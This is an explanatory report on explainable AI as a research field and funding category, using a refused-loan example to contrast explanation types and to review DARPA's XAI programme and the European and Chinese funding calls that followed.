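# Explainable AI as a funded research area: what funders and regulators mean by it, and how it relates to interpretability research

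## What does it mean to explain an AI system?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research that aims to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. DARPA (the US defence department's research agency) and many other funders have used the name for work they fund, and legislators have written demands for explanations into rules on automated decisions. The subject exists because developers now build most AI systems with machine learning.

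When people write a program by hand, they choose every rule in it. If a bank's program refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, a reader can find that line in the code, and the programmer can explain why the limit is 40. A developer who trains a model instead collects past cases, such as a hundred thousand old loans with a record of who repaid, picks a general form for the model, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs closely fit the record. The resulting model predicts repayment well, but nobody chose its parameters one by one. The usual training procedure optimises only for accurate prediction, so it doesn't favour models that a person could follow.

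Publishing the file would not solve this. People call such a model a "black box", which can mean two things. *ISO/IEC DTS 6254*, a 2025 draft of an international standard on explainability, separates them. A closed box is a system whose outputs are all that outsiders can get, typically because the owner keeps the rest secret. An opaque box is one whose workings a person cannot understand even with full access. The draft notes that millions of parameters are not usually an intelligible representation of a decision process. The term "black-box model" covers both cases below.

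Many automated systems are used without explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. People accept such systems because mistakes have minor consequences or because thorough testing has earned their trust. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanations matter when the people who define a problem cannot put everything they care about into the training goal. A medical case that Lipton (2016) took from earlier work, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, illustrates this. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had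 lowered their risk. Testing the model's accuracy on the same hospitals' records would not have revealed the problem, since the pattern was real, so someone had to examine what the model had learned.

### A refused loan

The rest of this report follows one example, in which a person with a low income and high debts applies to a bank for a loan. A model uses the applicant's income, debts, number of late payments and dozens of other items to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. The estimate is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan.

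Suppose the model is a gradient-boosted ensemble of several hundred decision trees, as in the version of this example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions that ends by slightly raising or lowering the score. Anyone can read one tree. But a question about income may appear in two hundred of them, each time combined with different other questions, and no line in the file gives the total effect of a low income on this applicant's score. The bank may still have to explain the refusal to the applicant. In India, for instance, the central bank's Fair Practices Code requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the possible explanations: the weight of each factor, which a tree ensemble does not have; the factor that mattered most according to a simpler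 approximation of the model; the change that would have reversed the decision; or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards. These explanations may not all give the same reason.

The right explanation depends on who is asking. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM, works through a similar loan case, and four of the people it covers are relevant here.

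A person who is refused a loan wants to know the main reasons and what would change the decision. A good answer would tell them that the bank would have approved the loan if their debts had been 9,000 instead of 14,000, rather than explain how decision trees work.

The loan officer must decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggested showing the officer similar past applicants. If most people with comparable incomes and debts failed to repay, a recommendation to deny the loan looks sound. If even the closest matches are very different from this applicant, the officer has reason to hesitate.

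The public authority that supervises the bank cares about the behaviour of the system as a whole, because the law applies to all of the bank's decisions. It wants to know whether the model treats some protected group worse across all applications, and the reason for one refusal provides almost no evidence of that.

The developer wants to improve the model, so they want to see where its predictions are uncertain or wrong. An explanation for the developer can include technical detail that would confuse the applicant.

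These interests can conflict. Advice that helps an honest applicant also helps someone who only wants to look creditworthy. Lipton pointed out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their score without making them any more able to repay. A bank therefore has a motive to tell applicants less than it tells its own staff.

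In practice, developers seem to have received most of the explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single decisions. They used them to check models before release, and organisations rarely passed them on to the people affected. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, still describes the output of current tools as aimed at developers and alien to people without experience of machine learning. A survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, supports this, though it covered only 34 researchers and practitioners, all of whom had used explanation methods. Fifteen of them had trouble explaining the results to end users. Only three named compliance with regulations among their goals,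 which suggests that few were trying to answer a supervisor's questions.

### Kinds of explanation

The four people differ first in how much of the model they ask about. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate local explanation with a rejected loan application. The applicant and the loan officer need a local explanation, while the supervisor mostly needs a global one. Neither explanation can replace the other, because the strongest factor across all applications may be debt, even if this refusal was mainly due to late payments. An accurate explanation of this refusal may also not hold for the next applicant, whose figures differ slightly.

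One way for a bank to explain its decisions is to use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. The classic example is a points score, in which applicants gain points according to their income band, lose points for each late payment, and are refused if their total is below a fixed threshold. Lipton noted that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for training its models by logistic regression, a method that gives each factor a fixed weight. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a more elaborate lending model that computes several partial scores and then combines them, so a reader can examine each part separately. The model comes with short summaries of single decisions that are consistent with the full model, and it received a recognition award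 in a public challenge on explainable machine learning.

Alternatively, the bank can keep its several hundred trees and add a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. This leaves the model unchanged, so the bank gives up no accuracy. For many systems, post hoc explanation is also the only option. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, a well-known advocate of inherently interpretable models, prefer such models wherever they are feasible, but concede that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way.

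How simple is simple enough? Lipton distinguished three things that people may have in mind when they call a model transparent:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the application form and the model's parameters and work through every step to the result in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has a meaning that someone can put into words, such as "three or more late payments in the past year".
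- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure itself well enough to prove, for example, that it always arrives at the same solution.

If a well-understood procedure such as logistic regression set the points, a points score with ten entries passes every test of transparency. With two thousand entries, it fails the test of simulatability. Lipton concluded that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Readable parts can also mislead. In a weighted model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Someone who read a positive weight on its own could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

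### Faithful and persuasive explanations

A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it may not match how the model works. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the model's output, while persuasiveness is the degree to which people believe it. Suppose the model marked the applicant down mainly for living in a certain district, and the debts hardly affected the score. A letter giving high debt as the reason will convince almost everyone, including the applicant, because the debts are high and banks do refuse people for that. But that explanation is false for this decision, and it leaves out the role of the district, which the supervisor would most want to know about.

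The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a *rationale*, the information on which the system based its decision, from a *justification*, information that would suffice for the decision whether or not the system used it. It defines an explanation as either of these in a form that humans can understand. The letter about debt could therefore count as an explanation, which is a good reason to check, for any rule or funding call, whether it requires a rationale or also accepts a justification.

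Lipton warned early on that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton compared this to admissions officers crediting their choices to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality", words that often hide racial or gender discrimination. The problem is worse with models that generate text, whose explanations, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, may sound coherent without reflecting what the model does.

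A good explanation needs more than faithfulness. If the model would have approved the same applicant at a different age, telling the applicant so is faithful, but the applicant can't act on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases but never sufficient. They make an exception to the faithfulness requirement for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

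### "Explainable", "interpretable", "transparent"

The terms researchers use do not match these distinctions. Lipton gave the first clear statement of the problem in 2016, observing that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. The literature suggested to Lipton that they had no agreed meaning for it. Some meant that a person could see how the model works, and others meant that the model came with post hoc explanations. A human loan officer is interpretable only in the second sense, because the officer can give reasons for a refusal although nobody can read the workings of the officer's brain. Lipton advised anyone who claims interpretability to say first which kind they mean.

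Authors and institutions have since defined interpretability and explainability in different ways. Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can explain itself, or be presented, in a way that people understand, which makes interpretability hard to distinguish from explainability. Arya and colleagues say they use the two words more or less interchangeably. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk framework that is now under revision, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision and interpretability concerns why. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reverses these definitions. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the terms by audience in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He defines explainability as explanation for ordinary people, such as a patient who asks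 about a diagnosis, and interpretability in the narrow sense as explanation for scientists. The published version of the international standard, ISO/IEC (2025), acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term.

*GFGE* (Zhong, October 2026) still found no consensus on how interpretability and explainability relate. One camp holds that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, another that an explainable model is always interpretable but not the reverse, and a third that the words mean the same. Formal definitions of what an explanation is supposed to achieve are also rare. When Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, only 11 per cent contained one. The model's sorting matched the researchers' own judgement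 in 88 per cent of a small sample, and at that error rate papers with a formal definition would still be a minority.

"Transparent" also has two meanings. Lipton uses it to mean that people can understand a model's mechanism, while NIST uses it to describe how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. A bank that published its data sources, error rates and complaint procedure would be largely transparent in NIST's sense, even if nobody on its staff understood its model.

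From here on, *explainable AI* means both research and methods meant to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does, and the label funders give such work. *Interpretability* means the study of how a model produces its outputs. Where an author or funder uses it to mean explainability, the wording will make that clear. *Transparency* has the meaning given by the law or funder being discussed.

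A neural network is a model made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. *Mechanistic interpretability* research explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal representations and computations that cause it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka borrow a comparison from the researcher Chris Olah, who likened this research to taking a compiled computer program, which people cannot read, and working out what its parts do.

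## How did explainable AI become a funded research area?

Explainable AI got its own line in the US defence budget in the 2017 fiscal year, when DARPA began a research programme of that name. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), in August of that year.

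The idea was older than DARPA's call, which cited work on explaining AI systems from 1975 onwards, including a 2004 paper on small military units that already had "explainable artificial intelligence" in its title. Early systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so a system could print its steps as an explanation. But these systems were expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world. Machine learning systems worked much better but had no readable steps to print. In a 2019 progress article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that the printed steps had never been enough, because a summary of a system's inner workings does not give users the understanding they need.

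### Six questions and one kind of user

The day after the call appeared, DARPA briefed potential applicants. In the slides for that briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), listed six things that a user of an AI system should be able to find out but cannot: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

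A local explanation can show why the system made one choice over another, but a global explanation is needed to show when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. Correcting an error requires both an explanation and someone who can change the model.

DARPA defined the intended user as an end user who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations and so needs to understand the reasons for them. Its two examples were an intelligence analyst, who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate, and a test operator, who must decide how to use an autonomous vehicle or aircraft on future missions. In the loan example, the loan officer is in this position. DARPA's design includes no one like the refused applicant, who never uses the system, or the public authority that supervises the bank. The programme's results therefore bear mainly on whether explanations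 help someone work with a system, and much less on what a bank owes the people it turns down.

Gunning and Aha write that DARPA called the programme "explainable" instead of "interpretable" or "transparent" because it aimed to make systems understandable to people through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation. A model that only its developers could understand would not have met this aim.

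### Three ways to build an explainable system

DARPA asked each development team for an explainable model and an interface that presents the model's explanations to the user. It described three strategies for the model and let applicants combine them or propose something else.

*Deep explanation* means changing a neural network's design or training so that it learns features people can recognise or produces explanations along with its answers. One suggestion was to train a second network to write the explanations, much as networks already captioned pictures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a later set of slides, illustrates the kind of result DARPA had in mind with a system that identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker and gives as its reasons that the bird is black and white and has a red spot on its crown.

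*Interpretable models* are the inherently interpretable models described in the previous section. DARPA's examples included short lists of rules, models of cause and effect, and grammars that break a scene into parts. DARPA wanted to fund these even if they performed worse than the best available methods.

*Model induction* treats any existing model as a black box. A program feeds the model many inputs, observes the outputs, and builds a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. A bank could do this with its several hundred decision trees by submitting thousands of slightly altered applications and fitting a small set of rules to the outputs. The rules would be a post hoc explanation.

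From the start, DARPA's funding covered faithful explanations as well as ones that need not be faithful. The call made room for the latter in two places. DARPA noted that the second, caption-like network could generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features that the original network used. For example, a network that has learned what people say about woodpeckers can mention the red crown even if the original network relied on the tree bark in the background. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, that explanation would be a justification but possibly not a rationale. Under model induction, DARPA also suggested techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

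### The assumed trade-off

In its call, DARPA described an "inherent tension" between a model's predictive accuracy and its explainability. It wrote that the methods that perform best, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, and that the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, are often less accurate. If that is right, no single method is best for everyone, because a hospital and a film-recommendation service will want different balances of the two. DARPA therefore planned to fund a range of methods and let future developers choose among them.

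Gunning's slides show the tension as a chart, with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning is near the top for accuracy and low on explainability, decision trees are at the opposite end, and about a dozen other methods lie between them. The goal was to make the methods more explainable while keeping their accuracy high. The slides label the explainability axis "notional", meaning that nobody had measured explainability, and there was no agreed unit for doing so. The chart therefore shows what experts at DARPA believed in 2016 rather than measured results. Gunning and Aha reprinted it three years later, writing slightly more cautiously that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. Cynthia Rudin and others reject this assumption, at least for tabular data such as the bank's loan records.

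### What counts as an effective explanation

DARPA's call also sought a psychology team, separate from the development teams. It would summarise what psychologists know about explanation, advise the other teams, and then turn the theories into a computational model that predicts how well a given explanation will work for people. The model was due after 24 months, and DARPA planned to test every year after that whether it could predict the results of the development teams' explanations. A working model would have let developers compare many versions of an explanation before recruiting anyone for an experiment.

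Until then, explanations had to be tested on people. DARPA described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research challenge in its own right and proposed five measures. The table below lists them, each with an invented example from the bank.

| Measure | What it covers | A loan officer would do well on it by |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and useful an explanation is | rating the explanations as clear and helpful |
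| Mental model | Users' grasp of single decisions and of the whole system, and their ability to predict what it will do | predicting which of ten new applications the model will refuse |
| Task performance | Whether users make better decisions with the explanation | approving fewer loans that end in default without refusing more good applicants |
| Trust | Whether users trust and use the system appropriately | following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong |
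| Correctability | Whether users can find errors and correct them | noticing that the model counts one debt twice and getting this fixed |

DARPA counted correctability as extra credit and conceded that it was beyond most techniques of the time. Gunning and Aha include it when they show the original framework, but their table of measures for the evaluations omits it and has no other measure of how a user corrects an error. The table adds "explanation goodness", for which evaluators compare an explanation with a list of criteria.

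An officer may be satisfied with an explanation and make worse decisions because of it, so high satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation does well on the other measures. The framework also has no direct measure of faithfulness. The mental-model test comes closest, since an officer who believes a false account of the model will tend to predict its decisions badly. But a false account can still lead to correct predictions. If people in a certain district usually have high debts, an officer who thinks the model uses debts will often predict correctly even when the model actually uses the district.

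The evaluators planned to have users do the same task under four conditions: with an explainable system showing all its explanations, with that system showing only some of them, with that system showing none, and with the best ordinary system, which had no explanations. Comparing full explanations with none would show what the explanations contribute, because the underlying model is the same. Comparing the explainable system with the ordinary one would show whether users do better with it overall, even after any accuracy lost in making the model explainable.

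### Money and teams

Gunning told applicants to expect eight to twelve development teams, each with a budget of roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. These were planning figures, and in the formal call DARPA stated that it had not set funding levels for individual awards, which would depend on the proposals and the money available.

DARPA spent $11.1 million on the programme in the 2017 fiscal year, according to its February 2018 budget document. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. Neither document gives a total for the programme. The first three years add up to about $47 million, which excludes the 2020 request, since actual spending may have differed, and any later years. The amounts for 2018 and 2019 are consistent with the planned rates, at which eleven teams would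 have cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year.

DARPA chose eleven development teams. Gunning and Aha report that five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), with partners at the company MacroCognition and at Michigan Technological University. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work.

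The teams' projects had little in common beyond the label:

- Rutgers University explained a model's conclusion by choosing examples from its training data. A system that classified a face as angry would show similar faces, along with some dissimilar ones.
- The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) worked on simulated drones. Its interface drew a map of a mission and divided the flight path into segments that the system could explain one at a time.
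- Texas A&M University trained simple models to imitate complex ones, then used the simple ones for the explanations.
- Carnegie Mellon University developed ways to find which training data had most influenced the behaviour of a system that learns by trial and error.
- Raytheon BBN, a defence contractor, matched individual neurons in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then report that it called an object a bicycle because neurons for both had responded.
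- Charles River Analytics, a research company, searched a network's internal representations for concepts that people use. It then added and removed those concepts to see how the output changed, and built a causal model from the results.

The projects at Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics are closely related to what researchers now call mechanistic interpretability, since both projects looked inside a network for the representations behind its behaviour. DARPA funded them as explainable AI, as steps towards giving an analyst or operator an explanation. The two fields therefore differ partly in purpose, and funders have not always separated them.

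Interest also grew quickly outside the programme. Gunning's update from November 2017, six months into the research, reproduces fourteen headlines from that year on AI that cannot explain itself or on efforts to change this. By 2019 the main conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction had all held workshops on the subject. It is hard to tell how much of this DARPA caused, because neural networks were spreading at the same time and would have created interest anyway. DARPA also moved into a neighbouring field with its Assured Autonomy programme, which it described as an outgrowth of XAI. The programme aimed to guarantee that learning systems stay within safety limits whether or not a user understands them. By 2019 its budget was $17.5 million, almost as large as XAI's.

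### What DARPA dropped

DARPA had planned for teams to start with their own test problems and then, from late 2018, work on common problems set by the Navy evaluators. The common problems were meant to avoid tailoring a unique problem to every project, according to the call. In 2017, Gunning's candidates for these problems included answering questions about pictures, recognising activities in video, playing strategy games and driving simulated vehicles.

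The plan changed. The second phase was named "Comparative Evaluations" in the call, but "Government Evaluations" in the schedule that Gunning and Aha printed in 2019, and the teams now had a say in choosing the problems. DARPA eventually gave up on shared problems. It isn't obvious what single test would suit both a drone simulator and a system from the University of Texas at Dallas that recognised activities in cooking videos.

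Still, the loss was serious, because the programme aimed to map out the options so that later developers could choose among them, and that requires comparable results. If Rutgers reports that examples help users classify images and PARC reports that maps help users manage drones, nobody learns whether examples work better than maps. Likewise, the programme could show that each of the three strategies was workable, but it had no common test for comparing them.

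The computational model of explanation also came to nothing. In its February 2018 budget document, DARPA had promised the model for 2019, together with a demonstration that it could predict how well explanations would work. The 2019 schedule in Gunning and Aha's article lists a "theoretical model" instead. Yet in its March 2019 budget request, DARPA still promised to refine a computational model and improve its predictions in 2020.

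IHMC summarised the theories, produced methods for measuring the quality of explanations and users' understanding, and drew a diagram of how explanation is supposed to work. In the diagram, an explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model improves performance, and the user's initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust. The evaluators used the diagram to organise their tests. It shows which factors should affect which others, but it could not be used to predict how much a particular explanation would help a particular user, so developers still had to run experiments.

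### What the user studies found

The programme held three rounds of evaluation, the first in the autumn of 2018. Gunning and Aha wrote that explanations from a system built by the research institute SRI International, which answered questions about images and video, substantially improved users' performance in initial studies. They also reported that in experiments at Rutgers, explanations of unfamiliar images made people reason more accurately about a model, and explanations of familiar ones helped them judge when to trust it. Their article gives no participant numbers or effect sizes. Gunning managed the programme and Aha led its evaluation team, so both had a stake in it.

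In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues from the Oregon State University team had 124 people without expertise in AI watch a program play a simple strategy game. One of four groups saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the program's output. Another saw bars showing the program's predicted reward of each type for each possible move. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw no explanation.

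Only the group with both explanations understood the program significantly better than the group with none. But that group also had a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations its members predicted the program's next move worse than everyone else. DARPA's framework counts both understanding and prediction as part of the mental model, so results within that one measure could conflict, and a team that reported only the understanding scores could have shown a clear success.

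Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the whole programme in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021. They counted about 12,700 participants across the teams' user studies, a large number for this kind of research. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A researcher guided the other 1,900 or so. DARPA had named analysts and military operators as its target users, but most of the evidence comes from people with little at stake and no experience of those jobs. An explanation that helps a paid participant identify birds may be of no use to an analyst who has spent ten years looking at satellite images.

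The retrospective reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only the decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. These general findings are plausible and fit the Oregon State result, but the preference for explanations is the least informative, because people may also like false explanations.

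Gunning, Vorm and colleagues also revised DARPA's starting assumption. They concluded that explainability can improve a model's performance, because a system trained to give reasons as well as answers may learn a better representation of the world. For instance, a network that has to mention the woodpecker's red crown must learn to detect it. They added that explainability may not improve performance in all cases and that researchers still need to find out when it does.

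This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, because a few good examples are enough to refute the idea that explainability always reduces accuracy. But each team in the programme compared its model with ordinary ones on problems it had largely chosen itself, so the results don't show how often explainability helps or how much it reduces accuracy when it doesn't. The gains may also have come from the extra information usually needed to train a system to give reasons, such as people's written descriptions of birds, which can improve a model even if nobody reads its explanations. To check, a team would have to give an ordinary model the same descriptions and see whether the explainable model still did better.

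## What have other public funders meant by explainable AI?

European and Chinese funders took up the term "explainable AI" while DARPA's XAI programme was running or soon after it ended, and DARPA returned to the term in 2026 with a different aim. Calls for proposals are a good guide to what each funder means by it, because funders use them to set out what applicants should deliver and often how they will judge the results.

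### CHIST-ERA: explanations for the people affected

CHIST-ERA is a consortium of national and regional research funders, most of them European, that runs a joint call on two new topics each year. Its *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* (2019) covered explainable AI and computing for environmental sustainability, with an indicative budget of about €16 million for both. Teams needed partners in at least three countries, and each partner received its money from its own country's funder.

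CHIST-ERA said it chose the topic because explanations matter for people's trust in AI and for its social acceptance, and because a "right to an explanation" for decisions that affect an individual seemed likely. The second reason concerns people such as a refused loan applicant, whom DARPA's design did not include. CHIST-ERA also told funding applicants that people with different levels of technical knowledge need different explanations, and asked them to consider what level is appropriate for whom. A project on bank lending could therefore have worked on separate explanations for the loan applicant, the loan officer and the supervisor.

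CHIST-ERA expected that developers would have to design explanation into a system from the start, including when they collect data and train the model. For example, a bank would check its old loan records for bias before training on them, and might choose inputs that an applicant can recognise and change. But the expected impacts also included methods for adding explanations to existing systems, so a team that only wanted to build a post hoc method could also apply.

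The call is vaguer about what makes an explanation good. CHIST-ERA wanted objective benchmarks and measurements "at the human and the technical levels", and suggested evaluating how explanations enhance transparency, trust and usability. DARPA had wanted users to trust a system appropriately, which sometimes means trusting it less. A project that counts any increase in trust as success can succeed by giving a bad model a persuasive explanation. Technical measurements might reveal this, but CHIST-ERA's topic description doesn't mention faithfulness. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, it leaves open whether an explanation has to give the system's rationale or only a justification.

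According to ERA-LEARN's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019*, a page in a directory of joint European calls, CHIST-ERA received 162 short proposals and 79 full ones, and funded 18 projects across the two topics. The French research agency published a list of the selected projects with French partners, ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019* (2021). Eight of the nine appear to belong to the explainable AI topic, and they vary a lot:

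- ANTIDOTE uses argumentation to explain AI in digital medicine.
- INFORM works on the interpretability of neural networks for radiomics, the extraction of measurements from medical scans.
- XPM explains predictions of when machines will need maintenance.
- XAIface measures and improves the explainability of face recognition.
- CIMPLE uses explainable AI to counter manipulated information.
- iSee lets users share their experience of explanations with other users.
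- CausalXRL and GraphNEx develop explanations for particular kinds of machine learning.

INFORM won explainable AI funding with "interpretability" in its title, so the evaluators can't have distinguished sharply between the two terms. Judging by the titles, none of the eight projects concerned lending, hiring or welfare benefits, which are obvious cases for a right to an explanation. Some of the projects without French partners may have covered these areas. Still, the call's legal argument doesn't seem to have led to much funding for research on the decisions it was about.

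### Horizon Europe: one property of trustworthy AI

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission planned to open a topic called "Explainable and Robust AI" in November 2023 with €30 million, but cancelled it that month. It opened a revised version in April 2024 with €15 million, enough for two projects of €7.5 million each. *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, a page by Ideal-ist, a network of advisers on EU research funding, includes the revised topic's text and results.

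The Commission halved the budget for the revised topic and added generative AI, which the cancelled text, also kept by Ideal-ist, doesn't mention. In the revised text, the Commission wrote that explaining the rationale behind a generative system's outputs "is normally not possible with current explainable AI methods", so the new topic posed a harder problem than the cancelled one.

In this call, the Commission described trustworthy AI as robust, safe, reliable, attentive to fairness, in line with European rights, and able to give "adequate, meaningful and complete explanations when relevant, or insights into causality". Each part of that phrase would lead to a different project. For example, an explanation that is meaningful to a loan applicant would have to leave out most of how several hundred decision trees scored the application. Research teams also needed to contribute to only one of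 two outcomes, better robustness or better explainability, so a team could choose robustness even though the call's title begins with "Explainable" and its description of the research covers both.

The Commission was clearer than CHIST-ERA about faithfulness. It wanted a system to explain how it "has reached a conclusion" in a way meaningful to the user, and to indicate when it has reached the limits of its operation. Taken literally, the first demand can be met by a rationale but not by a justification.

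The Commission asked for general solutions with "an acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency", but didn't say how much loss is acceptable. It thus accepted the trade-off that DARPA had assumed in 2016. It also didn't set a common test of explanations. Applicants had to propose their own indicators and benchmarks, include the social sciences where appropriate, and take part in a separate EU innovation challenge on explainability and robustness. By the end of a project, the technology had to move from an early concept to something that works in a laboratory or a realistic setting. None of these conditions required a project to show that anyone understood an explanation.

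Ideal-ist's page lists 131 proposals, of which 92 scored above the quality threshold, with requests totalling €673 million. The Commission retained three, one more than planned, and the cut-off was the maximum score of 15 points. European researchers evidently proposed far more work under this label than the Commission would fund, but it is unclear how much of it concerned explanation and how much robustness.

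One of the winners was probably AIXPERT. *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), an article from HaDEA, the EU agency that manages such grants, describes the project's aim as AI that is explainable, transparent, accountable, autonomous and robust. That is almost exactly the topic's wording, though the article doesn't match projects to topics. The start date of June 2025 also fits. It is given in *AIXPERT*, a page from ILSP, the Greek institute that coordinates the project. AIXPERT is building a platform of AI agents that can enclose other models, whatever their internal design, and explain them all in a consistent way. The team will test it in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, education and the creative industries.

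A bank could add such a platform to its existing loan model. But a platform that works with any model can't rely on the internals of a particular one, so its developers would have to show for each model that the explanations are faithful. The Commission's remark about generative AI suggests that this will be difficult.

HaDEA describes other projects that use the same vocabulary for different work. EXTRA-BRAIN replaces ordinary neural networks with ones modelled on the brain, which should learn from few examples and use less energy. One of its three test areas is digital finance. TURING builds generative models that follow the laws of physics, for uses such as weather and nuclear energy. HaDEA calls the treatment of uncertainty a precondition for interpretable results in that project. A forecaster can use an uncertainty estimate to judge how far to rely on a prediction, but the estimate doesn't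 explain why the model made it.

### China: theories of learning and tools for science

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, runs a programme on "explainable and generalizable next-generation artificial intelligence methods". In the programme's 2022 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, NSFC promised to combine rules with learning so that deep learning would no longer be a "black-box algorithm". This sounds close to DARPA's original aim, but most of the research NSFC requests serves a different purpose.

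Translation accounts for a little of the difference. A translator's note in NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) says that the Chinese word in the title, 可解释性, can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable". The translator chose "explainable", while NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a summary for the university's researchers, uses "interpretable". The latest guide includes fusion reactors and aircraft engines, which a reader would not expect from either word.

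NSFC has kept the same three core problems since 2022. The first, the basic principles of deep learning, covers how a network's behaviour depends on the settings that developers choose before training, what kinds of relationship a network can represent, how large its errors will be on new cases, and whether training reliably converges on a solution. In Lipton's terms, this is algorithmic transparency, an understanding of the training procedure rather than the trained model. A proof that training converges would be useful to the bank's developers but would not explain why the bank refused the applicant.

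The second core problem is to build accurate, explainable and general methods that combine rules with learning and need little labelled data. The third is to apply new AI methods in science. Each year's guide lists the specific directions that NSFC will fund, and few of them mention explanation. The table counts the directions whose descriptions use the Chinese word or, for 2025, its English equivalents. Each cost is the planned number of grants multiplied by the planned grant size.

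| Guide | Directions listed | Directions that mention explainability | Planned grants | Planned direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 3 | 26 to 33 | RMB 34 to 44 million |
| 2025 | 17 | 4 | about 24 | RMB 48 to 60 million |
| 2026 | 11 | 1 | about 9 | RMB 22 to 30 million |

The 2025 budget is roughly $7–8 million. Four of that year's directions mention explainability. Only one, on large models that diagnose rare diseases, resembles what CHIST-ERA had in mind, since a doctor would want reasons for a diagnosis. In another, on brain-inspired networks, NSFC wanted better explainability than existing designs have but didn't say how to measure it.

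The other two use the word in a different sense. NSFC asked for "explainable AI methods" that combine deep learning with physics models to reveal how complex chemical reactions work. It also wanted "interpretable" methods for materials science that produce formulas "with clear physical meanings" linking a metal's composition and structure to its performance. In both cases, scientists want to use the model to explain the chemistry or the metal. A chemist can test a reaction mechanism found this way in the laboratory, while the reasons behind a refused loan are much harder to check.

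Counting mentions of explainability misses several directions that are also about how models work. In 2025, NSFC asked for research on how large models reason in several steps and learn from examples in a prompt, and on "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new cases long after it has learned its training data. One of the largest grants in NSFC's newest guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), is for explaining scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as they grow, and for checking the results on models with at least a billion parameters. This work counts as interpretability in a broad sense, but it is aimed at people who build models.

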